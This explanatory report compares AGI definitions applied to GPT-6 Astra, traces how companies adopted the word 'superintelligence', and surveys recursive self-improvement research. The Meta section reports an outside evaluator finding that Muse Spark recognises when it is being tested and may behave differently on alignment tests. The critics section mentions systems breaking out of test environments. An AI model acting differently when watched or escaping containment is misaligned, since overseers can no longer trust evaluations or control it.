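While the Microsoft clause was in force, OpenAI had a reason to be careful about such scales, because lawyers on either side could have quoted a published one in a dispute about AGI. Fortune (2025) mentions a Wired report that OpenAI debated internally whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress. By September 2026 the legal risk had largely gone.

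### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes grading AI systems separately on performance and breadth. Performance runs from emerging through competent, expert and virtuoso to superhuman, while breadth is either narrow or general.

An emerging system performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A competent one reaches at least the median among skilled adults, an expert one the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th, while a superhuman one outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, to be rated at that level. Physical tasks don't count, and autonomy isn't required, so a system that acted only on request could still be expert and general. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, requires AGI to be highly autonomous.

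Under this scheme, AGI does not have to arrive at a single moment. The researchers classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI", already a kind of AGI. They thought "competent AGI" was closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI, and judged that no system had reached that level.

Astra is clearly past "emerging". Whether it is "competent" depends on how skilled adults would do on the same tasks. Few mathematicians could match its FrontierMath score. On AutomationBench, Astra's 41.4 percent would make it competent at office workflows if the median office worker would score 35 percent, but it would fall well short if that worker would score 80 percent.

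DeepMind has since tried to supply such comparisons. As 吴 describes, it published a framework in March 2026 that divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including perception, attention, learning, memory and social cognition. Evaluators test a model on unpublished questions, give the same questions to a representative sample of people, and see where the model falls in the human range. Good tests were scarce for half of the abilities, so DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones. Results from such tests would be the right kind of evidence for deciding whether Astra is competent. The AGI Society noted in September that no one had yet tested Astra directly on several of the dimensions researchers have proposed.

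### The Hendrycks definition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of co-authors published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. They define it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make that measurable they borrowed from psychologists' leading theory of human abilities, and arrived at ten domains:

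- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, divided among narrower abilities that are tested separately. An AGI would score 100 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent. The journalist Jeremy Kahn took GPT-5's score to mean that models still fell short of a well-educated person.

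No domain gives more than 10 points, so a model can't make up for a missing ability by excelling at another. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A model with that zero could still score 90 percent if it were perfect at everything else. A person who couldn't form new long-term memories would also score 90 percent, but couldn't hold most jobs. The total can therefore make a model seem closer to AGI than it is, and the weakest domain is often more informative.

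The 2025 paper came out too early to score Astra, which would surely do much better than GPT-5 on reasoning. Astra also scored 96.3 percent on OpenAI's test of finding details in texts of about half a million to a million word fragments. It would probably fail on memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't accept a long text window as a substitute for long-term memory, because the model forgets everything once the session ends. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work, which helps within a project. But Forrester's analysts still say its self-learning "dies with the run", though they are friendlier to the AGI claim than most.

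Brockman would object to marking Astra down for this. When Stratechery's interviewer asked him whether AGI needs a model that learns continuously, he answered that how a system stores its memories is one of the "details". He cares about whether it learns from its user and adapts. That is reasonable, since people also rely on notebooks. But if notes count as memory, someone has to show that Astra with its notes remembers as well as a well-educated adult, over months and across unrelated jobs.

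### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

The same dispute about memory explains why Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. The test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore counts the actions a player needs and compares that number with the median for people who completed the same level. About 500 members of the public supplied the human figures.

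ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

- With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down.
- With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses the record when it gets long.

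The first condition resembles solving a maze while repeatedly forgetting everything about it except what you wrote on a notepad, so you waste effort working out the same things again. ARC Prize's measurements fit this explanation. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved under both conditions, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer word fragments and were about 3.66 times faster.

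The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, with reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7 percent through the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. The best run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

OpenAI had argued for these settings before it released Astra. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematics problem, and finish the video game Pokémon FireRed, yet scored badly on ARC's small games. With reasoning retained, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI says the settings match real use and don't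 specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

Both scores are legitimate. The 99.9 percent score is a fair estimate of what a customer gets, and human testers could also remember their reasoning between moves. The 62.7 percent score is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same minimal setup and ARC Prize can read everything the model carries forward. ARC Prize will report both from now on, but it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra's 62.7 percent falls short of that.

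Many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol's figure came from a different harness, the Standard one. The Next Web admitted that it had done this, and OpenAI's results table lists the two numbers side by side, with the change of harness in a footnote. Using the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement.

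Astra was also not the first system to get a perfect or nearly perfect score. In August Nvidia reported that its own agent system had scored 100 percent on the benchmark's 25 public games. According to TechRepublic, that system used Claude Opus 5, which scored only about 30 percent without the added memory and tools. The public games are easier to do well on than the semi-private ones ARC Prize used for Astra, because developers can study them, but the result again shows how much the software around a model contributes.

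Astra's efficiency may be the more impressive finding. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep falling short of people on this measure. "As efficiently as a human" is still ambiguous, though, because Astra used fewer actions but far more energy than a person would. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a cent's worth of electricity in a 90-minute session.

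ARC Prize concluded, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales similarly told Information Age that the test covers one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general.

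### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus judges AGI claims by a bet he made at the end of 2024. Marcus and Brundage agreed, at 10:1 odds, on ten tasks that AI might or might not be able to do by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, was the optimist. In brief, the tasks are:

1. Watch a new film and explain its plot, characters and twists.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
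3. Write engaging short biographies without making anything up.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again with little or no help.
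9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

According to the AGI Society, the two men regarded success at eight or more of the ten tasks as strong evidence of general intelligence. Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, so a system that passes must produce at least one Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel-level achievement. Probably no human who has ever lived could do eight of these tasks.

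When OpenAI launched Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks in the bet (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). That seems too harsh for the tenth task. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed within days a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra then put it into computer-checkable form and verified it. The bet is about arbitrary proofs and this is only one, but it is a very hard one. The ARC-AGI-3 results are also some evidence of progress on the fourth task, although ARC's games are much simpler than most commercial ones.

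Even on a generous count, nobody had shown that Astra could do eight. It would also be wrong to credit Astra with finding the Navier–Stokes proof. The AGI Society warns against adding up the abilities of different systems when the claim is about one of them.

### One system, several verdicts

The research and consulting firm Forrester set a more lenient standard in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that acts autonomously toward goals in different domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools, and it expected AGI to come in four stages. In the first, "competent AGI", the software is effective within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester's analysts concluded that Astra had reached this stage, though "just barely". They deserve credit for publishing their criteria a year in advance, but most people wouldn't call a system general or autonomous if it works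 in one domain at a time under close supervision.

| Standard | What a system must do | GPT-6 Astra at its launch |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, "emerging" | Match an unskilled person or do somewhat better, across most cognitive tasks | Passes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 |
| Forrester's first stage | Work in a domain under close supervision | Passes narrowly |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Solve unfamiliar games with its reasoning preserved | Passes with 99.9 percent, though ARC Prize doesn't count this as proof of AGI |
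| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Solve the same games with only its own notes | Falls short with 62.7 percent |
| Levels of AGI, "competent" | Match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Undecided without more human comparisons |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Hendrycks definition | Score 100 percent across ten domains | Probably fails on long-term memory |
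| Marcus–Brundage tasks | Do at least eight of ten | Fails |

### Whether AGI came in 2023, in 2026 or not yet

Some researchers think the September announcement was several years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that a chess engine learns only one task. He said a language model also learns one task, predicting the next word, but has to learn a great deal about the world to do it well, and people can then give it an open-ended range of tasks.

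One objection is that language and thought are separate in people. Some patients with brain damage can't speak or understand words but can still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such division between language and reasoning, so the evidence from people doesn't apply to them. That seems a good answer.

The harder objection is that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig keep only half of the original idea of AGI, since the models of 2023 had the breadth but not the human level of ability. If AGI means "not narrow", they are right, but the term can no longer help anyone decide whether Astra is a turning point.

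Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness looks instead at how a system gets its abilities. He told Musser that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power on simple questions. It would be more compact than a human mind and have read less, yet learn and reason better. A machine that took over every job in the economy would be AGI by the charter's definition, but not by Bach's criterion if it had needed too much data to learn those jobs.

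On ARC-AGI-3, Astra learns a new game from fewer moves than most people need, but only after a training run on more than 100,000 processors. Bach counts that training as part of the learning. Someone who disagreed might object that people also benefit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and that nobody lowers their scores to account for it.

Goertzel himself isn't persuaded either. In 2025, according to Fortune, he said that GPT-5 was nowhere near true AGI because it lacked real understanding, continuous learning and experience grounded in the world. He told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it only did faster what he could already do on his own. He still finds that it lacks a creative spark.

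His first remark is about his own work and doesn't hold for Astra in general. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, one term of which had not changed for more than 80 years. Goertzel, whose doctorate is in mathematics, presumably couldn't have done either over a weekend. He could reply that improving a known bound is skilled work within an existing approach, and that by creativity he means inventing the approach. That distinction is reasonable, but by the same standard most professional mathematicians wouldn't count as creative.

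Before Astra existed, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who claim AGI has arrived mistake high benchmark scores, which companies can often game, for flexibility in the real world. ARC-AGI-3 addresses the concern about gaming, since its semi-private games are new to the model, but it can't establish real-world flexibility, for the reasons ARC Prize gives. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney, in Information Age, thinks no benchmark could settle whether AGI has arrived, because the term has no stable definition.

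### How AGI came to mean superintelligence

Forrester's analysts accuse the critics of moving AGI "out toward superintelligence instead of just calling it". They single out Marcus, who helped develop the Hendrycks definition but answered Huang with the tasks from his own bet. The analysts think several of those tasks look more like superintelligence, and they are right about the prize-level ones. But Astra probably fails the Hendrycks definition too, so Marcus could have reached the same verdict with that milder standard.

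Critics have raised the bar for AGI, and so has OpenAI, whose alternative definition, "generally smarter than humans", describes something above the human level. Agüera y Arcas says that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call superintelligence, while others are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to turn into superintelligence, since people are unlikely to be the cleverest things possible, but in principle they kept the two ideas separate and had a term for each.

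Much of the merging may be due to AI's uneven abilities, not bad faith. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do trivial things that Astra can't, and he is very likely right. But if AGI has to match people at everything, including the tasks that are hardest for machines, the first system to qualify would be superhuman at most things. By the time it reached the human level at its worst skill, it would be far above that level at mathematics, programming and anything else it learned early. Gubrud predicted something similar in 1997, when he doubted that there would be a distinct human-level stage.

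People who define AGI by average performance, or by a majority of tasks, can announce it much sooner. Brockman's claim makes the most sense under that kind of definition, but the public may have a stricter one in mind. Siegler asked why, if AGI is here, his computer can't get his mother home from the airport. He complained that a declaration like this wrongly suggests the whole world will change overnight, and that the disappointment will feed the backlash against AI.

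## Superintelligence as a company's product goal

Before 2023, the word "superintelligence" appeared mostly in writing about how AI might end in catastrophe. OpenAI was the first company to use the word, in 2023, for a team whose job was to prevent such a catastrophe. Two years later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was using it for an assistant that people would talk to through their glasses. Meta and Microsoft already had teams with "superintelligence" in their names by September 2026, when analysts were arguing over whether critics had redefined AGI to mean superintelligence.

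### From a danger to a company name

In July 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, warning that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, and the team set itself four years to find a way to control systems much smarter than people.

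OpenAI's team wrote in a footnote that it chose "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level", and its argument depended on that difference. OpenAI taught its models to behave partly by having people judge their answers, which works only while the judges can tell a good answer from a bad one. People might still be able to judge an AGI's answers, since AGI is about breadth, as the Center for AI Safety put it in its newsletter, but they would not be able to judge a superintelligence's. So the team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level first, then give it vast computing power to work on aligning a superintelligence.

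The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Leike heavily criticized the decision, according to VentureBeat.

The next month Sutskever founded a company with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked at Apple. They called it Safe Superintelligence, a name that reflected its purpose (Hetzner, 2024). On its website, the founders promised "one goal and one product" and wrote that the company's name was also their "entire product roadmap".

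Sutskever and his co-founders didn't define superintelligence, so journalists did. VentureBeat described it as a hypothetical agent far superior to the smartest human, which is roughly Bostrom's idea. ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* described it as "AI systems that are smarter than humans", which might include a system only slightly smarter than the average person.

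The founders said they would advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead", but they didn't explain how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead. Their plan did help preserve the meaning of "superintelligence", because a company that intends to sell nothing until it has one has no lesser product to give the name to. Meta and Microsoft release new models every few months and could give the name to one of those.

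### Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence"

Meta formed Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 to deliver "personal superintelligence for everyone", a goal that Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called grandiose. Zuckerberg explained the goal on July 30, 2025, in a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He reported "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" and said superintelligence was "now in sight", but did not define the term.

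He did describe what it would do for its owner. It would help you reach your goals, make things, have adventures, be a better friend and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". He said the most useful kind would be one that "knows us deeply", and it would learn about its owner through glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears.

An AI does not need to beat the best humans in practically every field to know someone deeply and help with their goals. A secretary of ordinary intelligence can do that after working for the person for twenty years. Yet Zuckerberg also expected AI to discover things "that aren't imaginable today", which sounds like what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. Zuckerberg used a much milder meaning to describe the product than the old one he relied on to explain why the technology was momentous.

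"Personal" had a clearer meaning. Zuckerberg contrasted Meta with others in the industry who, he said, wanted to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work" and leave people living "on a dole of its output". He didn't name them, but the first phrase is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. On this account, "personal" describes who directs the system and doesn't specify how capable or autonomous it is.

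He wrote only that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He didn't mention the possibility that nobody would be able to direct superintelligence. The danger he described was AI that replaces "large swaths of society", which is a worry about what companies choose to build.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

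Microsoft had started using the word "superintelligence" for medicine a month before Zuckerberg's letter. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that a system called MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of a set of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

On November 6, 2025, nine days after its new contract with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI alone, Microsoft announced a Superintelligence Team led by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. Unlike Zuckerberg, Suleyman (2025) began *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* with the usual meanings. He wrote that AGI is often seen as the point at which AI matches people at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond that.

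He then argued against building such a system. He said that nobody he had met, in the laboratories or in government, had a reassuring answer to how people would control a system that keeps getting smarter than they are. Because it could keep improving itself, people would have to contain it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every company and government that had one would have to succeed.

His alternative was "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. He expected a series of them, including one for medicine, and thought each would be easier to control than an all-purpose system. He also wanted AI to help produce cheap clean energy and to give everyone a companion that would help them learn, get things done and feel supported.

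The argument that narrow systems are safer is reasonable for a program that can only diagnose diseases, which is unlikely to escape the control of the hospital that runs it. But a companion that helps with learning, work and emotional support can deal with almost any subject, so it needs some other safeguard.

Suleyman's claim about benefits is weaker. He promised "almost all the benefits of AI" without the extreme risks. A set of specialized systems might deliver most of what people hoped for from an all-purpose superintelligence, but he offers little support for this beyond the diagnosis result.

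Here is how the two founding texts compare with Bostrom's definition:

| | Bostrom | Meta, July 2025 | Suleyman, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system will do | Left open, since the definition is about ability | Help each user pursue personal goals | Work on problems such as diagnosis and clean energy, and act as a companion |
| Must it far exceed people in practically every field? | Yes | Not stated | No; he rejects this as a design goal |
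| Loss of control | Not part of the definition, though a main subject of his 2014 book | No mention beyond "novel safety concerns" | A long discussion, and his main reason for limiting the system |

A medical superintelligence, like Deep Blue, doesn't meet Bostrom's standard for superintelligence, and a series of such systems wouldn't be a single intellect. Suleyman therefore weakened the standard, but he did so openly, giving the old meaning and explaining why he wanted something else. In 2025, Zuckerberg used his own meaning without giving readers the old one for comparison.

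### Other replacements for "AGI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred the term "powerful AI" because he found "AGI" imprecise and too burdened with science fiction and hype. He described a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work on its own for days or weeks at a time, and could run in millions of copies. This is much closer to Bostrom's superintelligence than anything in Zuckerberg's 2025 letter, even though Zuckerberg used the word "superintelligence" and Amodei did not choose it as his label.

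Amazon has used the phrase "useful general intelligence", which was the slogan of the startup Adept. David Luan, a co-founder of Adept, joined Amazon in 2024 to build agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The phrase seems to express a priority, that agents should do dull jobs reliably, more than a different idea of general intelligence. A tool can be useful without being general, as a spreadsheet is, and Amazon's San Francisco laboratory kept "AGI" in its name.

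The companies gave different reasons for moving away from the term "AGI". Amodei objected to its vagueness. Suleyman rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" because he thought people should first ask what the technology was for. OpenAI's superalignment team needed a word for something more capable than AGI. Vagueness isn't a good reason to switch to "superintelligence" if the new term is also undefined, as it was at Meta and Safe Superintelligence. There was probably also a commercial reason, which none of them gave. By 2025 the public associated AGI with OpenAI, so a company trying to catch up had little to gain from announcing that it was pursuing a rival's goal.

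### Meta's models and Zuckerberg's second account

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model on April 8, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes it as "the first step toward a personal superintelligence that understands your world". The sample requests are for everyday tasks: turning a sudoku into a web game, teaching a user to make a latte with the coffee machine in a photograph, and putting red and green dots on pictures of food for a pescatarian with high cholesterol.

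The safety section of the same announcement is closer to the older literature. Meta tested Muse Spark for loss of control and found that the model lacked the autonomy and dangerous tendencies needed for the scenarios Meta had considered. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model recognized when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found early evidence that this awareness may change the model's behavior on a few alignment tests, which makes good behavior in a test somewhat less reassuring. Meta judged that this was not a reason to withhold the model.

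More models followed:

- Muse Spark 1.1, in July, brought Meta "closer to our vision of personal superintelligence", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*.
- Muse Glimmer, in August, was small enough to run on a home computer with a single graphics card, as Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported. Meta let anyone download it.
- Muse Spark 1.3, in September, was the model with which Meta said it had drawn level with its rivals, the claim in the title of Wheatley (2026), in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*.
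- Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October, remember what matters about a user from one conversation to the next and keep working toward a goal when they meet obstacles.

Meta also called the October models a step toward personal superintelligence, though it hasn't claimed to have reached it. Because Meta has never said what reaching it would involve, it can describe any release as a step. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) defines the phrase as AI that "understands an individual's goals and preferences", which doesn't mention being smarter than people.

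Zuckerberg had meanwhile moved toward the stronger meaning. According to Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he wrote in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that the question was no longer whether superintelligence would exist but who would have access to it. On August 10 he expanded the argument into a long essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He now described superintelligence as "beyond human capacity" and gave whole sections to existential risk and to keeping superintelligence under control, both of which he had left out a year earlier.

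His answer to both is a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He thinks the same holds for business and computer security. He concludes that the safest course is to give superintelligence to everyone and avoid a single system that nothing else can check.

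Zuckerberg acknowledges that an AI that improves its own efficiency might get 100 times as much out of each unit of computing power. If such a system ran on 2 percent of the world's computers, it would have the equivalent of 200 percent, against 98 for everyone else. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies put enough computing power into self-improvement to stay competitive, while reserving the "significant majority" for people's own goals. But in the example people already have 98 percent of the computers and still have less effective computing power, so his plan works only if the improvements spread to everyone's systems before the leader can use its advantage. He says that AI companies copy innovations within months, but he doesn't show that this would be soon enough.

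Zuckerberg also changed the meaning of "alignment". For OpenAI's team in 2023, it meant getting systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. He defines it as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours", and complains of a model that wouldn't help draft a letter to parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing was unethical. His complaint about preachy software is fair, but he goes on to argue that once billions of people use and scrutinize their own superintelligent agents, companies "will have solved alignment". Billions of people use Facebook and still disagree about whether it serves their interests. Adding more people also doesn't address Sutskever and Leike's worry that people can't reliably check the work of something much smarter than they are.

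### Microsoft's models

Microsoft has used its label most literally in medicine. In March 2026 it launched Copilot Health, which combines a person's medical records with lab results and readings from wearable devices, and described it as progress toward medical superintelligence, according to Fitt Insider's *Microsoft Launches AI Health Copilot* (2026). Explaining a blood test in plain language is helpful, but it is much less than outperforming physicians on the hardest published cases. When Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic announced a joint health model, Suleyman spoke more cautiously of "frontier medical intelligence". That October, Microsoft AI still used the stronger phrase in the title of *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). For its public consultation on a code of conduct, *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), it kept "humanist" in the title but dropped "superintelligence".

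The Superintelligence Team has also acquired a more ordinary business purpose. In an interview in Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026), the team's leader, Ali Farhadi, described its long-term mission as self-sufficiency. In October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Suleyman told employees the model beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter as much computing power to train.

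A base model of this kind isn't domain-specific, because it learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, images and other data. Tuning it for particular industries afterwards, as Microsoft could say Farhadi's team does, is a reasonable way to make specialized products, but it adds the limits in the last stage of development. Anyone who wanted an unbounded system could start from the same base model.

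The seven models Microsoft released in November fit Suleyman's original description better, since several do one kind of job, such as programming, image generation or computer security. Microsoft marketed them on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the company's main coding model reaches 98 percent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the cost. It is odd for a superintelligence team to be known for a model slightly worse than a competitor's, even if the much lower price may make it a very good purchase.

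Suleyman still worries about the other kind of system. That same month he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, according to Abhijith (2026) in *Really, really nervous*. Abhijith also pointed out that Microsoft was still adding AI agents to Windows 11.

### Critics of the labels

Some critics think the companies have kept the word "superintelligence" but dropped what it implies. Platformer, which called Zuckerberg's August essay "facile, self-serving", complained that most chief executives can't imagine a "true superintelligence" causing significant job losses, let alone anything worse. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* saw mainly self-interest in the essay's vision of a future "primarily good for Meta". Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) observed that he treats AI as comparable to earlier disruptive inventions even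 as systems break out of their test environments. That comparison suits an assistant much better than it suits Bostrom's superintelligence, because no earlier invention could take over the work of inventing.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, has nearly the opposite complaint, because he takes Zuckerberg at his word. He told Fortune (2026) that Meta's path was "ultimately one of human replacement and disempowerment", and he wants governments to arrange a pause and steer companies toward AI tools that people can control. Suleyman would say that he is building such tools.

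The companies defend their adjectives as descriptions of real design choices. Suleyman wrote that he chose "humanist" to make clear that the work wasn't "some directionless technological goal" and would stay "grounded and controllable". That is a real commitment, because Microsoft would visibly break it by releasing a highly autonomous system with no limits on its domain. "Personal" commits Meta to less, since it is compatible with any degree of capability or autonomy. The August essay does give the word some content, including agents that serve their user's goals over Meta's and a private mode in which even Meta can't see the user's information.

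But the critics object mostly to the word "superintelligence", so defending the word "humanist" doesn't answer them. Hardly anyone would have accused Suleyman of relabelling if he had called his project "limited expert AI". That name might also have attracted fewer researchers, and his essay ends by inviting them to apply.

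## Recursive self-improvement, from self-rewriting programs to AI-assisted research

Zuckerberg's "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves and Suleyman's worry about AI that improves AI both concern recursive self-improvement, which people in the industry now shorten to RSI. The term spread quickly in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes its sudden popularity on social media after Anthropic reported how much of the company's programming its model was doing. When OpenAI published two posts about RSI on September 6, Willison (2026) wrote, "I think it's their new AGI", and noted that one post never spelled out the acronym. People use the term for several processes, most of which could continue for years without causing an intelligence explosion.

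### The strict sense

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did much to popularize the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. He meant an AI redesigning its own way of thinking. In this strict sense, a change to the system's design must make it better at designing the next change. A chess program that adjusts its own settings and then wins more games does not qualify, because playing better chess doesn't help it adjust its settings.

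In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea as the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite will be beneficial. Requiring a proof is meant to rule out harmful changes. But such proofs are extremely hard to find for any realistic program, and the Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design.

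The Japanese company Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia replaced the proof with trial and error in their Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. The system keeps a growing collection of programming agents that rewrite their own code. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the agents more than doubled their score, gaining 30 percentage points, on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs.

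The higher score doesn't prove that the agent has become better at rewriting itself, though it may well have, since rewriting an agent is a programming job. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a more direct check called the swap test. Researchers apply the early and late versions of a run's improvement procedure to the same starting system, with the same budget, and compare the results. Without this check, the later procedure might look better only because it had a better system to work on.

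Few researchers run the test. The three authors examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as RSI. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared an early and a late procedure from the same start on a matched budget. Only 22 percent of the 90 RSI studies evaluated two or more complete reruns, so many of the others may be reporting one lucky run. The untested systems may still have become better at improving, but the evidence for RSI in the strict sense is much weaker than the number of papers using the name suggests.

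Other researchers set a lower standard. To count self-improving systems, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) uses four conditions:

1. The system reads the record of its own performance and produces a modification.
2. The modification changes the system's own data, weights or harness.
3. The next round starts from the modified system.
4. The researchers report a numerical result on a named benchmark.

These conditions are easy to check, which makes them a useful operational definition. But a system could satisfy all four even if its tenth modification helped far less than its first.

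### The looser senses

By 2026 people also used "recursive self-improvement" to describe AI that writes the code at an AI company, AI that runs experiments for its successor, models that train on their own output, and models that keep learning after release.

Axios used two of these meanings within about four months. In January 2026, Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* said that models that "learn as they go" are "known technically as recursive self-improvement". Its main example was Google's interest in models that keep learning after training. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the term for AI that speeds up AI research. A customer-service model that learns a shop's returns policy on the job would fit the January meaning but not the May one, because it wouldn't help develop the next model.

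Willison defines RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", while Der Spiegel (2026) describes it as improvement in a loop. Both are fair summaries for general readers, but they leave out whether the loop speeds up.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, tried to sort this out by surveying 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They classify each method along two axes. One is what the system improves: its behavior in use, its weights during training, the evaluator that decides what counts as better, or the research process. The other is how far people have left the loop. A person may review every change, or let an automatic signal approve changes and audit the outcomes, or do neither. On these axes the different senses come out roughly as follows:

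| Sense of RSI | What improves | Who checks the changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes a company's code | The research process | People, usually with automated help |
| AI runs experiments for its successor | The research process | People audit the results, with rare exceptions |
| A model trains on its own output | The model's weights | An automatic signal, with people auditing |
| A model keeps learning after release | Its behavior, memory, tools or weights | Depends on the product |
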